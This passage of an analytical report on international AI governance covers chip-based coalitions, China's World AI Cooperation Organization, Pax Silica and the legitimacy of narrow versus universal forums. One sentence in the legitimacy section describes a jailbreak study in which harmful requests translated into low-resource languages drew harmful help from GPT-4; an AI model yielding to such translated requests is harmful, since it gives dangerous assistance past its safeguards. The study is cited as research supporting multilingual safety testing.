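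Aviation already has a similar system, in which the United States can bar a country's airlines from flying to the US if the country's regulator fails to meet international safety standards. If countries were certified this way for AI, each government would also inspect its own leading AI companies, so foreign inspectors would have fewer chances to learn trade secrets. Each government could choose its own legal method of meeting the standards. A few aligned states could start the system, but later members would qualify by their performance rather than by having a similar approach.

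The import ban looks like the weakest part, because an inspector can find a banned chemical in a refrigerator but can't tell by examining a car whether an uncertified model helped design it. In 1993, the parties to the Montreal Protocol decided that it was not feasible to ban goods made with ozone-damaging chemicals but no longer containing them. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and think export control systems would have to develop further.

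The proposal also leaves out AI that states build for their militaries or intelligence services. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that similar exemptions for defence and national security recur in the laws of the places it covers. A certified country could therefore apply strict rules to its companies while its army trained a dangerous model without any outside check.

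### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a coalition led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home against catastrophic risks, sharing the benefits of safe AI with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keeping non-members from undermining the first two commitments. The main penalty for non-members, or for members expelled for breaking the rules, would be losing access to advanced chips and large amounts of cloud computing.

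The plan depends on only a few countries being able to make advanced chips. According to O'Keefe, formerly of OpenAI, the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them.

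Members could reward outsiders that comply or join with subsidised use of frontier models, reserved computing power, help with adapting models to local needs, and cash. O'Keefe warns that a country might collect its share, leave the agreement and keep the chips or model weights. Members could reduce this risk by renting out computing power in their own data centres, since ending a rental is much easier than recovering shipped chips.

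Most states willing to follow the rules could join, and O'Keefe does not decide whether to limit membership to democracies. O'Keefe acknowledges that if China built an independent chip industry, the arrangement "would be seriously weakened unless China was admitted." If it stayed outside, China could use its own chips and sell them to other outsiders, which is the rival-supplier problem.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a stricter plan. It also relies on controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, aimed mainly at non-members, but it would have members restrict frontier development and even some research. A leading AI power would give up far more by complying with this plan than by following safety standards, so the same loss of chips is less likely to persuade it.

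### Penalties against a state with its own models

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022. The restrictions have probably held China back somewhat, but they are a poor test of whether a penalty can induce a state to join. A penalty encourages a state to comply only if complying would end the penalty. The United States meant to slow a competitor, and China could not have ended the restrictions by adopting a particular AI safety law.

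The American rules have also changed often. In 2025 the United States required a licence for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and later reversed the decision, as Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recounts. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) lists other changes. In May 2025 the US government announced it would withdraw a worldwide rule on AI exports before companies had to comply with it. In January 2026 it began reviewing sales of the more powerful H200 chip to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them.

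Such changes weaken a threat even when no rival supplier exists. If the state in the invented example thinks there is an even chance that members will soon drop the penalty, the expected penalty falls from $7 billion to $3.5 billion, and the expected value of smuggled chips falls from $1 billion to $0.5 billion. Joining is then worth $7.5 billion and staying out $8.5 billion, so the state waits.

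Enforcement is incomplete too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls depend on somebody being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, notice when it passes through a third country and stop restricted buyers from renting equivalent computing power. The controls don't provide any of these abilities. The large estimates of chip smuggling and the legal use of data centres abroad suggest that these gaps matter in practice.

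Forecasts about China's own chips vary. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes Chinese memory makers as catching up quickly and finds little evidence that a gap created by export controls would last long. But Huawei's output is still so far below Nvidia's that China probably cannot replace American chips soon. Chips therefore seem to give the United States temporary leverage, and a coalition that plans to use it would do better to negotiate early.

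Chip controls give much less leverage over models that already exist. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* notes that they cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained. They also do not stop those models from competing around the world, according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026). A country that loses access to American models can download Chinese ones, so countries with no frontier developers lose less by staying outside an American-led coalition.

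In June 2026 the United States showed that it could withhold models as well as chips. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Brookings reports that Anthropic suspended the models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. Access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July. Less than two weeks before the order, Anthropic had announced that it was extending Mythos access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026), an article from the American think tank Carnegie Endowment.

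The order would have been a poor incentive for safer regulation because it cut off allies regardless of how they regulated AI. A government that remembers it will be less likely to trust an American promise of access in return for strict rules, and may value a Chinese model more as a backup. Wang's *In the age of AI sovereignty anxiety* reports that a Chinese academic advised Beijing to use Trump's second term to make its technology indispensable to middle powers.

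The joining condition looks difficult for China to meet. China has its own models, so it would benefit less than most countries from access to American ones. Strict rules would burden its developers heavily, and its chips are improving. China might be more attracted by an American offer to limit US developers only if China did the same, a benefit it could not get by staying out. But this would be an agreement between the two leading AI powers, which a narrow coalition that excluded China could not offer.

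### A coalition without either AI power

Middle powers such as Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Canada and the larger EU members have considerable wealth and technology but cannot match the United States or China in AI. Several of them could form a coalition with a shared approach fairly easily. But it would not include the United States or China, the two states it most needed to influence, so its main task would be inducing outsiders to comply.

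Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a 2026 call for research proposals, argues that middle powers have leverage through the chip supply chain, capital, large markets, diplomacy and talent. It also predicts that the US or China will almost certainly build the first AI systems able to take over AI research. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) argues that middle powers can gain influence through partnerships that combine their different strengths.

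The chip supply chain looks like the strongest of these sources of leverage. According to Brookings, the American technology industry depends on Europe, Japan and South Korea for lithography machines, high-bandwidth memory, wafers and other supplies. If these countries threatened to withhold the supplies unless American developers accepted safety rules, the penalty for refusing could be severe.

But the threat could hurt the middle powers more than the United States. Brookings expects that even a cautious attempt at independence might lead Washington to restrict advanced chips, tighten cloud contracts or use its security ties to apply pressure. American export rules also cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies make with American technology. Japan's Noetra project, which is developing AI for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Brookings advises middle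 powers not to use their position to apply pressure, and values it mainly because it gives all sides a reason for restraint.

Winter-Levy and colleagues are more positive about supply-chain leverage, though they want it mainly to secure access to frontier AI. They think this leverage would be most valuable if AI advances quickly and the best systems stay far ahead of cheap alternatives. In that case, the United States would also have the strongest reasons to keep the best systems to itself. If cheap models stay close to the frontier, middle powers would need less from Washington but would have to worry more about the misuse of downloadable models.

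Market access is a gentler form of pressure, and it can work on companies without their governments' consent. Trager and colleagues note that Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft adopted EU privacy policy to keep access to the European market. Brookings reports that EU public bodies spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works, and it wants governments to commit part of such spending to AI from within the coalition. Governments could also refuse to buy models that had not passed a common safety test.

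However, a sales rule cannot stop a company from keeping a dangerous model for its own research or selling it only outside the coalition, and an accident could still harm people in the coalition's countries. Chinese developers that give their weights away also have less to lose from a ban on sales. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) concludes that middle powers "cannot pre-emptively regulate themselves out of an AI cyber crisis", and that the next comparable advance in cyber capability is unlikely to come from outside the United States or China.

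Size is another weakness. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), also from Chatham House, found that no middle power could feasibly compete with American and Chinese spending. Acting together would help, but Brookings doubts that European countries will pool enough money, because they still compete over whose company leads and where the computers are located. In July 2026 the EU offered up to €10 billion of public money for large AI data centres, while five American companies expected to spend more than $700 billion on capital investments that year.

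These doubts concern leverage over states more than cooperation among middle powers. Chatham House recommends that middle powers share information about threats, set up teams to respond to attacks across borders and negotiate with AI companies as a bloc. The companies want customers' trust and a stable digital economy, so they have reasons to cooperate even when their governments do not. Astralis Foundation suggests that middle powers could also test models independently and check agreements as neutral parties. The United States and China would have to want this service, but a country that tried to force either of them to comply would struggle to be seen as neutral.

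## How exclusion encourages rival organisations

A state left outside a coalition can also found its own organisation and invite all other countries to join. If enough of them accept, a coalition that hoped to spread its rules will face a rival with different rules. In July 2025 China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Critics of restricted membership can present this as a result of keeping China out of Western-led bodies, though China might have proposed it anyway.

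### How states contest an institution

Morse and Keohane (2014), in *Contested multilateralism*, describe how states use one international body to challenge another. Their definition requires an existing institution with a mission and established rules, and a dissatisfied coalition that moves its activity to a different institution whose rules or practices conflict with those of the first or change them significantly. The coalition's members may or may not belong to the first institution. The coalition can move to a body that already exists, which they call regime shifting, or set up a new one, which they call competitive regime creation.

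The process begins when the coalition wants a change but cannot get it through the existing body's procedures. The outcome then depends on whether the coalition has an alternative, whether others believe the coalition would use it, and whether anyone can block reform.

| Alternative available? | Do others believe the threat? | Can someone block reform? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | – | The existing body carries on unchanged |
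| Yes | Yes | No | The existing body adapts, and no rival appears |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A challenge becomes possible |
| Yes | No | – | A challenge becomes possible |

A credible threat to leave can produce reform without any new organisation. Rival organisations tend to appear when the threat fails, because existing members think it is a bluff or one of them vetoes the change. An alternative usually needs a powerful sponsor, since a group that includes states with money and influence can set up a working body much more easily than a group of weak states can.

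Morse and Keohane's clearest example is renewable energy. Germany, supported by Denmark and Spain, thought the International Energy Agency (IEA) paid too much attention to fossil fuels. Rich countries had founded the IEA in 1974 after the first oil shock, and its membership rules and procedures had hardly changed since. In January 2009, 75 states signed up to a new International Renewable Energy Agency, despite strong resistance from the United States and the IEA's own staff. Four years later the new agency had well over 100 signatories, including the United States and all but two of the IEA's other members. The IEA seems to have responded by becoming more positive about renewables.

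However, Germany was a member of the IEA, and the challenger in each of the main case studies was not a state that the existing body had refused to admit. Most challengers were insiders who could not get their way. The United States challenged the rules on boarding ships at sea without having ratified the treaty that contains them, but it stayed out of the treaty by choice. Exclusion can cause dissatisfaction, but these cases suggest that admitting a state does not stop it from building a rival.

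Morse and Keohane describe the process but don't offer a theory of when it happens. They do suggest ideas for others to test, including that unanimity rules encourage rival organisations because a single member can block any change. The Council of Europe's AI treaty and GPAI both require unanimity to admit members.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization on 26 July 2025, according to CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster. A foreign ministry official said the organisation would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would be open to any willing government, Outlook Business reported in *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

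Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

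China became the first country to ratify the agreement when its legislature approved it in early November. By then the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month, according to Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026).

Many governments showed interest without signing. The Shanghai conference that opened the day after the ceremony drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026).

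*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes the development of AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The ministry's short summary of the agreement does not cover voting rules, the budget or what happens to a member that breaks its promises.

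Under a draft that Kazakhstan's government published for consultation before the signing, members would cooperate on governance, standardisation and safe development "for civilian purposes only", and would try to narrow the technological gap between countries, according to Elgeldina's *Kazakhstan May Become Founding Member of New International AI Organization*. The organisation would therefore not cover military AI, which much national legislation also excludes. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a grouping of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI.

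None of this would require a member to test a model or delay its release. WAICO looks broad and shallow so far, although standards could eventually give it some depth. It was barely functioning in November 2026, when a Chinese spokesman said China would push to get it running, with a focus on practical cooperation and training for developing countries. At the July conference, President Xi Jinping had promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years.

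WAICO's support for open-source AI could matter more than its other aims. A coalition that wanted to reduce misuse might restrict publishing the weights of the most dangerous models. WAICO's members could then be promoting something the coalition forbade, which would be a conflict of rules in Morse and Keohane's sense. Such a conflict is hard to find at the moment. For example, RCC lists "safe, ethical and trustworthy" AI as one of WAICO's objectives, which would fit within the OECD's principles.

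### Pax Silica and the pressure to choose

The United States has also been building a grouping, Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025. It aims to secure supply chains for the minerals, chips, energy and data centres that AI needs, and to make members less dependent on suppliers that could cut them off, above all China. It doesn't set safety rules for AI models. Early signatories included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Israel and Australia. By October 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*.

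That membership fits a mix of the capability and geopolitical tests. Japan and South Korea make products essential to the AI industry. Kazakhstan, which joined in June 2026, makes no advanced chips, but it is the world's largest uranium producer, and the United States would rather have it as a partner than leave it to China and Russia.

Also in June, the United States gathered support for the AI Opportunity Statement. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the AI Opportunity Partnership* describes it as a "shared approach among partner countries" that focuses on pro-innovation regulation, support for startups, research and private investment. This is the similar-approach criterion, with light-touch regulation as the shared approach. The founders do not seem to have applied it strictly, since Kazakhstan signed even though it had brought a national AI law into force that January.

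Three weeks after joining Pax Silica, Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev spoke second at the Shanghai conference, after Xi, and said that no country should remain only a consumer of AI. In August, Reuters reported on a draft American letter telling signatories to choose between the two sides, though it is unclear whether Washington sent it. *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks* (Haidar, 2026) described growing pressure on Kazakhstan as Washington hardened its position, and Azattyq Asia's *Pax Silica или WAICO* said Kazakhstan was reportedly being asked to choose.

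Kazakhstan had not chosen between the two groups by late October, when RUSI still counted it in both. It also kept doing business with American companies. On 2 October, Kazakhtelecom signed an initial agreement for a data centre with the local arm of Firebird, an American developer that works with Nvidia. Firebird is a partner in a planned $10 billion site in the city of Ekibastuz, which the Kazakh AI minister says will run 100,000 advanced chips.

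If Kazakhstan left, the United States could do it serious harm. Both of Kazakhstan's national supercomputers run on Nvidia chips, and the first was delayed while the country waited for an American export licence. But the threat to cut off those chips is less credible than this dependence suggests, because doing so would lose American companies a customer and push Kazakhstan towards Chinese suppliers, which already provide parts of its AI infrastructure.

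Countries have been able to join both groups mainly because the groups require different things of their members. Nothing public about WAICO would stop a member from securing its chip supplies with the United States, and a supply-chain initiative does not prevent a country from sending engineers to Shanghai for training. A country would have to choose between the two only if one of the sponsors required it to.

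Kazakhstan may not be the only country in this position. Its AI ministry named Qatar as one of the 29 signatories in Shanghai, according to KT.kz's *Kazakhstan Becomes Founding Member of Global AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), and Qatar had joined Pax Silica in January 2026. RUSI and Azattyq Asia both describe Kazakhstan as the only country in both groups, so one of these accounts is probably wrong. If the ministry is right, an American ultimatum would also have to go to Qatar, which hosts a major US air base.

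### Did exclusion produce the Chinese body?

China's complaints are the best evidence that exclusion mattered. In the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi launched in October 2023, China objected to exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI and to the disruption of supply chains. When Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in 2025, he warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. By then GPAI, the G7's AI process, the Council of Europe treaty and the network of AI safety institutes had all taken shape without China.

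Pax Silica cannot have prompted the proposal, which came five months earlier. If anything, the proposal may have partly influenced Pax Silica, since the United States already knew that the Shanghai signing was coming when it held its June 2026 meetings.

The usual story is also missing a step from Morse and Keohane's account, in which a coalition finds that it cannot change the existing forum before turning to a new one. China is not known to have applied to GPAI and been turned down, or to have asked Western governments for a reform that they refused. It was admitted to the Bletchley Park summit, yet it proposed WAICO less than two years later. It had launched its 2023 initiative two weeks before that summit, when it already had its invitation. Complaining about exclusive groups is also a good way to recruit members, whatever the real motive.

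By 2023, American export controls on chips had probably angered the Chinese government more than any membership rule had, and admitting China to an AI safety forum would not have ended those controls.

China's behaviour in other fields gives some idea of how it might have behaved if Western governments had included it. It has been a member of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund for decades. In 2010 the IMF's members agreed to give China and other emerging economies more votes, but the US Congress held up the change until the end of 2015. In the meantime, China founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. This closely fits the theory, with a dissatisfied member, a blocked reform and a rich sponsor, but China already belonged to the existing institutions when it founded the new one.

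In May 2025, two months before it proposed WAICO, China hosted the signing of a convention in Hong Kong establishing the International Organization for Mediation. It did so although it was not excluded from existing bodies for settling international disputes. China has a judge at the International Court of Justice and belongs to the Permanent Court of Arbitration.

By contrast, China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 and the Basel Committee on banking in 2009, and it has not set up a rival to either. Both bodies gave China something it could not easily get elsewhere, such as access to markets or a say over rules its banks had to follow anyway. A seat in GPAI would have given it much less. Inclusion might prevent a rival when membership is valuable, but an invitation to a discussion forum probably won't.

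Chinese officials instead attribute WAICO's founding to the needs of developing countries. Xi described it as a response to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called it a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative. Ceremonial remarks like these are weak evidence of motive, but they fit what WAICO offers. China also has commercial reasons to want WAICO. Chinese companies give away their models to win users abroad, and an organisation that trains foreign officials and promotes open-source AI would help them.

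According to the membership lists, several WAICO members had a seat elsewhere. If exclusion were the main reason for joining, WAICO should consist mostly of states that had no such seat.

| WAICO signatory | Earlier Western-led commitments |
|---|---|
| China | Signed the Bletchley declaration (2023) |
| Brazil | Signed the Bletchley declaration; member of GPAI |
| Indonesia | Signed the Bletchley declaration |
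| Egypt | Adopted the OECD's AI principles |
| Georgia | Signed the Council of Europe treaty (2024) |
| Kazakhstan | Joined Pax Silica and signed the AI Opportunity Statement (June 2026) |

Brazil fits the exclusion argument least well. It had passed GPAI's values test and had not renounced anything it helped to draft, yet it still signed up to WAICO in Shanghai. Georgia signed the Council of Europe treaty on its first day and signed up to WAICO less than two years later. Both governments were adding a membership rather than replacing one they had been denied.

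For countries such as Laos, Tajikistan, Togo and Dominica, exclusion is a more plausible reason for joining WAICO. None of them belonged to GPAI, the G7 or the network of safety institutes, and none attended the Bletchley summit. Western governments built forums around shared values or advanced expertise and seldom considered small, poor states, though they mostly did not reject them. WAICO required only a signature and offered training. But these countries might have joined even with a seat in GPAI, since Brazil had one and still joined.

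China would probably have founded WAICO whatever the West did, because it has founded new bodies even in fields where it already had a seat in existing ones, and because WAICO serves Chinese companies. But exclusion helped WAICO attract members, because it gave China a grievance that many governments shared and left dozens of countries with no competing offer. If that is right, admitting China to a Western-led coalition would have done little to prevent WAICO, while admitting more developing countries, or offering them something useful, might have kept it smaller.

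### Two forums instead of one

Rival bodies may sometimes help cooperation. *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling* argues that setting one up takes resources and reduces what everyone gains from cooperating in the short run, but that dissatisfied states show they are serious by accepting these losses. The established members may then offer a compromise they would have refused before. The paper's case studies, on development finance and trade in genetically modified organisms, are meant to show that the argument is plausible, not to establish how often this happens.

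The UN Security Council's sanctions on people linked to al-Qaeda are a good example of pressure working. People on the list had almost no way to challenge it. In 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the EU law that applied the sanctions to a Saudi businessman, Yassin Kadi, and a Swedish foundation. The Security Council created an ombudsperson the next year to review requests for removal. After another European court ruling against the sanctions, it changed the procedure so that a recommendation to remove someone would stand unless the sanctions committee unanimously overruled it. By 2013, 26 requests had succeeded and three had failed. Morse and Keohane admit that this case comes close to plain non-compliance, but the threat of non-compliance clearly changed the rules.

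A rival organisation can also do work that an existing one neglects. The World Health Organization (WHO) took over an initiative for children's vaccines in the early 1990s, neglected it and closed it in 1999. A group that included the Gates Foundation then set up a vaccine alliance outside the WHO, which worked with industry much better than the WHO had. Results were more mixed for AIDS, where donors created a separate UN programme because they thought the WHO's approach was too narrowly medical. The programme helped reduce stigma, but the WHO, the World Bank and others kept their own AIDS programmes, so it largely added one more organisation to coordinate.

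A rival forum can produce stricter rules. In the 1980s, American companies wanted stronger patent protection abroad, but developing countries resisted in the UN's intellectual property agency, where each state had one vote. Rich countries moved the issue into world trade talks, and developing countries accepted strict patent rules because they feared losing access to the new trading system. The move worked because the new forum controlled something everyone wanted. WAICO doesn't yet control anything comparable. Pax Silica might, since its members lead in chip design and supply much of the equipment, materials and memory that AI computing needs, but the United States has not used it to ask for safety rules.

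Competition between the United States and China to provide AI training and access could benefit other countries. If China offers 5,000 training places, the United States and Europe have a reason to offer more, and a country like Kazakhstan can accept both offers. Duplicate bodies take up some of small governments' time and money, since the same few officials have to attend twice as many meetings, but they can skip the ones that aren't useful.

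Duplication is much more worrying for safety standards and warnings. If two bodies define a dangerous capability differently, a developer may have to pass two sets of tests, or its government may adopt whichever set is easier. Each great power could also cite its own forum as proof that it takes safety seriously, and so feel less need to agree with the other.

Splitting a network leaves fewer pairs of states able to warn each other directly. Twenty states in a single network form 190 such pairs, but two separate groups of ten form only 90. The 100 lost pairs would include the United States and China, whose link matters more than most of the others put together.

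If one state belongs to both groups, the number of direct pairs rises only to 100, but any member can reach any other through that state. A government in both WAICO and an American-led group could pass on a warning about a dangerous model, or tell each side how the other tests for one. This would be a poor substitute for direct contact, because neither side would trust that government with secrets and it might garble the technical details. Indirect contact is still better than none, and ordering the government to choose a side would end it.

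## How membership affects legitimacy

WAICO appealed to developing countries partly because Western-led AI bodies had given most of them no say. Their complaint was about legitimacy, a body's accepted right to set rules. Philosophers ask whether a body deserves this right, while survey researchers ask whether people think it does. The answers can differ, since outsiders may resent a coalition's rules even when they are excellent, and rules that protect nobody may still be popular.

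### Who decides, how they decide and what they achieve

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf, in *Governing in Europe* (1999), distinguished two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy depends on who has a say in decisions, and output legitimacy on whether the decisions solve people's problems. Vivien Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013), added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether officials follow their own procedures, explain themselves and listen to outsiders when making decisions.

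Suppose three governments with similar AI laws discover that a new model can break into hospital computers, and they make the developer fix this before release. Hospitals in the other 190 UN member states are safer too, so output legitimacy is high. If the three governments publish their testing methods and let independent scientists check them, throughput legitimacy is also high. But nobody in the other 190 countries had a say in how dangerous a model must be before the three governments act. If the three had first asked every UN member to agree on a threshold, input legitimacy would have been much higher, but the developer might have released the model before the talks ended.

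Schmidt thinks strong output can partly make up for weak input, and vice versa. Good procedures cannot make up for either, though secretive or corrupt ones can discredit a body that does well on both. A narrow coalition therefore has to justify itself mainly by its results, which depend on its coverage. A coalition of the EU and South Korea would leave out most of the world's people and most frontier AI, so it would be weak on input without gaining much on output.

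Including more countries can also improve a coalition's results. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, expect like-minded alliances to achieve the deepest cooperation on AI, but they want poorer countries to have more access to the bodies that write technical standards, so that the standards are more legitimate and fit different needs. Safety testers who work only in English, for example, would miss failures that appear in other languages. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu, and got harmful help from the model 79 percent of the time.

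### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane, who also helped develop the account of how states contest institutions, proposed a standard for global bodies in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They rejected the idea that the consent of states is enough. Many governments do not represent their people, and weak states often cannot afford to refuse what strong ones propose. They also rejected global democracy as a requirement, because nobody knows how to create it at present. Their own standard has five parts:

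1. Democratic states consent to the institution, and continue to do so.
2. The institution does not take part in serious injustice, especially violations of basic human rights.
3. It provides benefits that people would otherwise lack, and no feasible alternative would do much better.
4. Its conduct broadly matches its stated procedures and goals.
5. It gives outsiders enough reliable information to judge its work and challenge its aims.

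Buchanan and Keohane treat legitimacy as a less demanding standard than justice because people disagree about what a just world order would look like and need institutions they can support in the meantime.

The standard does not require every state to belong, so a narrow AI coalition could meet it. But the fourth requirement would be a problem for a coalition that claimed to choose members for their regulation but really chose allies, as Davis's research suggests it might. The fifth conflicts with the secrecy that makes small groups useful for sharing test results. A coalition could reduce this conflict by publishing its testing methods, thresholds and reasons for admitting or refusing each candidate, and keeping secret only the details of weaknesses developers have not fixed.

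The first requirement is harder to apply because it is unclear whose consent counts. Every democracy in the coalition has consented to its rules, but if the coalition refuses to sell advanced chips to a democracy outside it, that country is subject to rules it never accepted.

### Do people in countries without frontier AI deserve a say?

The United Nations warned in 2024 that the effects of AI could fall on most people "without their having any say in the decisions for doing so", as IISD, a sustainable development think tank, reported. Secretary-General António Guterres repeated the complaint in July 2026, calling AI an experiment on societies "without a plan, and without consent", according to the United Nations' *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust*.

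The legitimacy argument is that people should have some influence over decisions that expose them to a serious danger they cannot avoid. A farmer in Malawi could die in a pandemic that somebody started with the help of an American or Chinese model, even though Malawi has no frontier developers. If the United States and China decided between themselves how much risk of a global catastrophe to accept, about four-fifths of the people bearing that risk would live in other countries.

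This principle has no obvious limit. The philosopher Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), concluded that it would give virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything, because almost any decision might affect somebody far away. But the case for applying it is stronger for frontier AI than for most decisions, because the possible harm is very large and outsiders can do little to protect themselves.

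Another objection is that a coalition regulating its own developers makes outsiders safer, so outsiders may have a complaint against those who create the danger but have little complaint against the coalition. This seems right as long as the coalition restrains only its own members, although it still decides how much danger remains. A coalition that denies chips to outsiders, or bans products from countries it has not certified, exercises power over them directly, so it also owes them an explanation, a realistic way to qualify and some means of appeal.

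Supporters of like-minded coalitions also reply that universal bodies give an equal voice to governments that do not speak for their people. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies in 2024. The UN General Assembly also gives a majority of its votes to the 97 smallest member states, which have less than 5 percent of the world's population.

Buchanan and Keohane also argue that autocratic governments do not represent their people, which is a serious objection to assuming that a UN majority speaks for humanity. But it does not justify excluding a country because it has no AI industry. Botswana and Jamaica are democracies that took part in neither of the first two AI safety summits, while Saudi Arabia took part in both. Excluding an autocratic government also leaves its people with nobody to represent them in the coalition, though they remain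 as exposed to AI's risks as before.

People outside a coalition therefore have a strong claim to receive warnings, to know how the coalition assesses risks and to have someone represent their interests. Their claim to an equal vote on every rule is much weaker, and an autocrat's claim to vote on their behalf is weaker still. Scientists and civil society groups can provide some of this information and representation where governments will not, but the coalition usually has to invite them too.

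### The 118 countries

*Governing AI for Humanity*, the September 2024 report of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, provides the best-known figure on exclusion. It examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD principles, the G20 principles and the Bletchley declaration. Of the UN's 193 members, 118 (about 61 percent), mostly in the global South, were parties to none of these initiatives, and only seven countries were parties to all of them.

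At most seven countries could have joined all the initiatives, because one was a G7 statement, so the contrast between 118 and seven is less striking than it looks. The advisers also left out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, all open to every member state. The figure of 118 therefore counts countries excluded from a sample of clubs and summits, and many of them had taken part in AI diplomacy elsewhere.

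The figure of 118 is also out of date as a count of countries with no forum for discussing AI governance. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN telecoms agency ITU, still estimated that more than 100 countries had no meaningful voice. But delegations from 163 countries attended the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. If all 163 were UN members, only 30 members were absent, so at least 88 of the 118 attended. One of the meeting's chairs described many member states as "eager to finally have a say", according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

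A state can attend a meeting without influencing it. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes a shortage of participation despite the many forums, because only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most important ones. A government with two officials working on technology can sign a declaration but cannot send experts to every drafting session.

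### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus in August 2025. *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (UN General Assembly, 2025) limits both to non-military AI. The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and write an annual report on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, based on existing research. The report may inform policy but not prescribe it.

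Any state's citizens can serve, but no more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The United States and China can therefore fill at most four of the 40 seats between them. Tech Policy Press warned that this limit could exclude world-class experts. Losing them would probably be tolerable for a panel that reviews published research, especially since it can consult outside experts. It would be a much bigger problem for a body that had to test the latest models itself.

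Guterres chose the 40 experts on the UN's AI panel from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. Ukraine objected to the Russian expert's links with state institutions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

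Much of the debate was about procedure. Britain's representative urged the members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those rules. The EU and 15 other countries called the panel's independence essential to its legitimacy. Having 40 nationalities on the panel would not help much if governments believed that its members were taking instructions. Tony Oweke, who had represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that scientific bodies lose authority if they fail to balance political legitimacy with scientific credibility.

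### The American objection

The United States has objected to both bodies. When the UN launched the Dialogue in September 2025, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* described the United States as the only country to push back. In February 2026, Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

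Before the vote on the panel, the American diplomat Lauren Lovelace complained that the selection had not been transparent and that the UN was exceeding its mandate. She said the United States would not give up authority to bodies that "may be influenced by authoritarian regimes" and would instead support "like-minded nations" that encouraged AI development in line with shared values, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. American allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel anyway, as did China and Russia.

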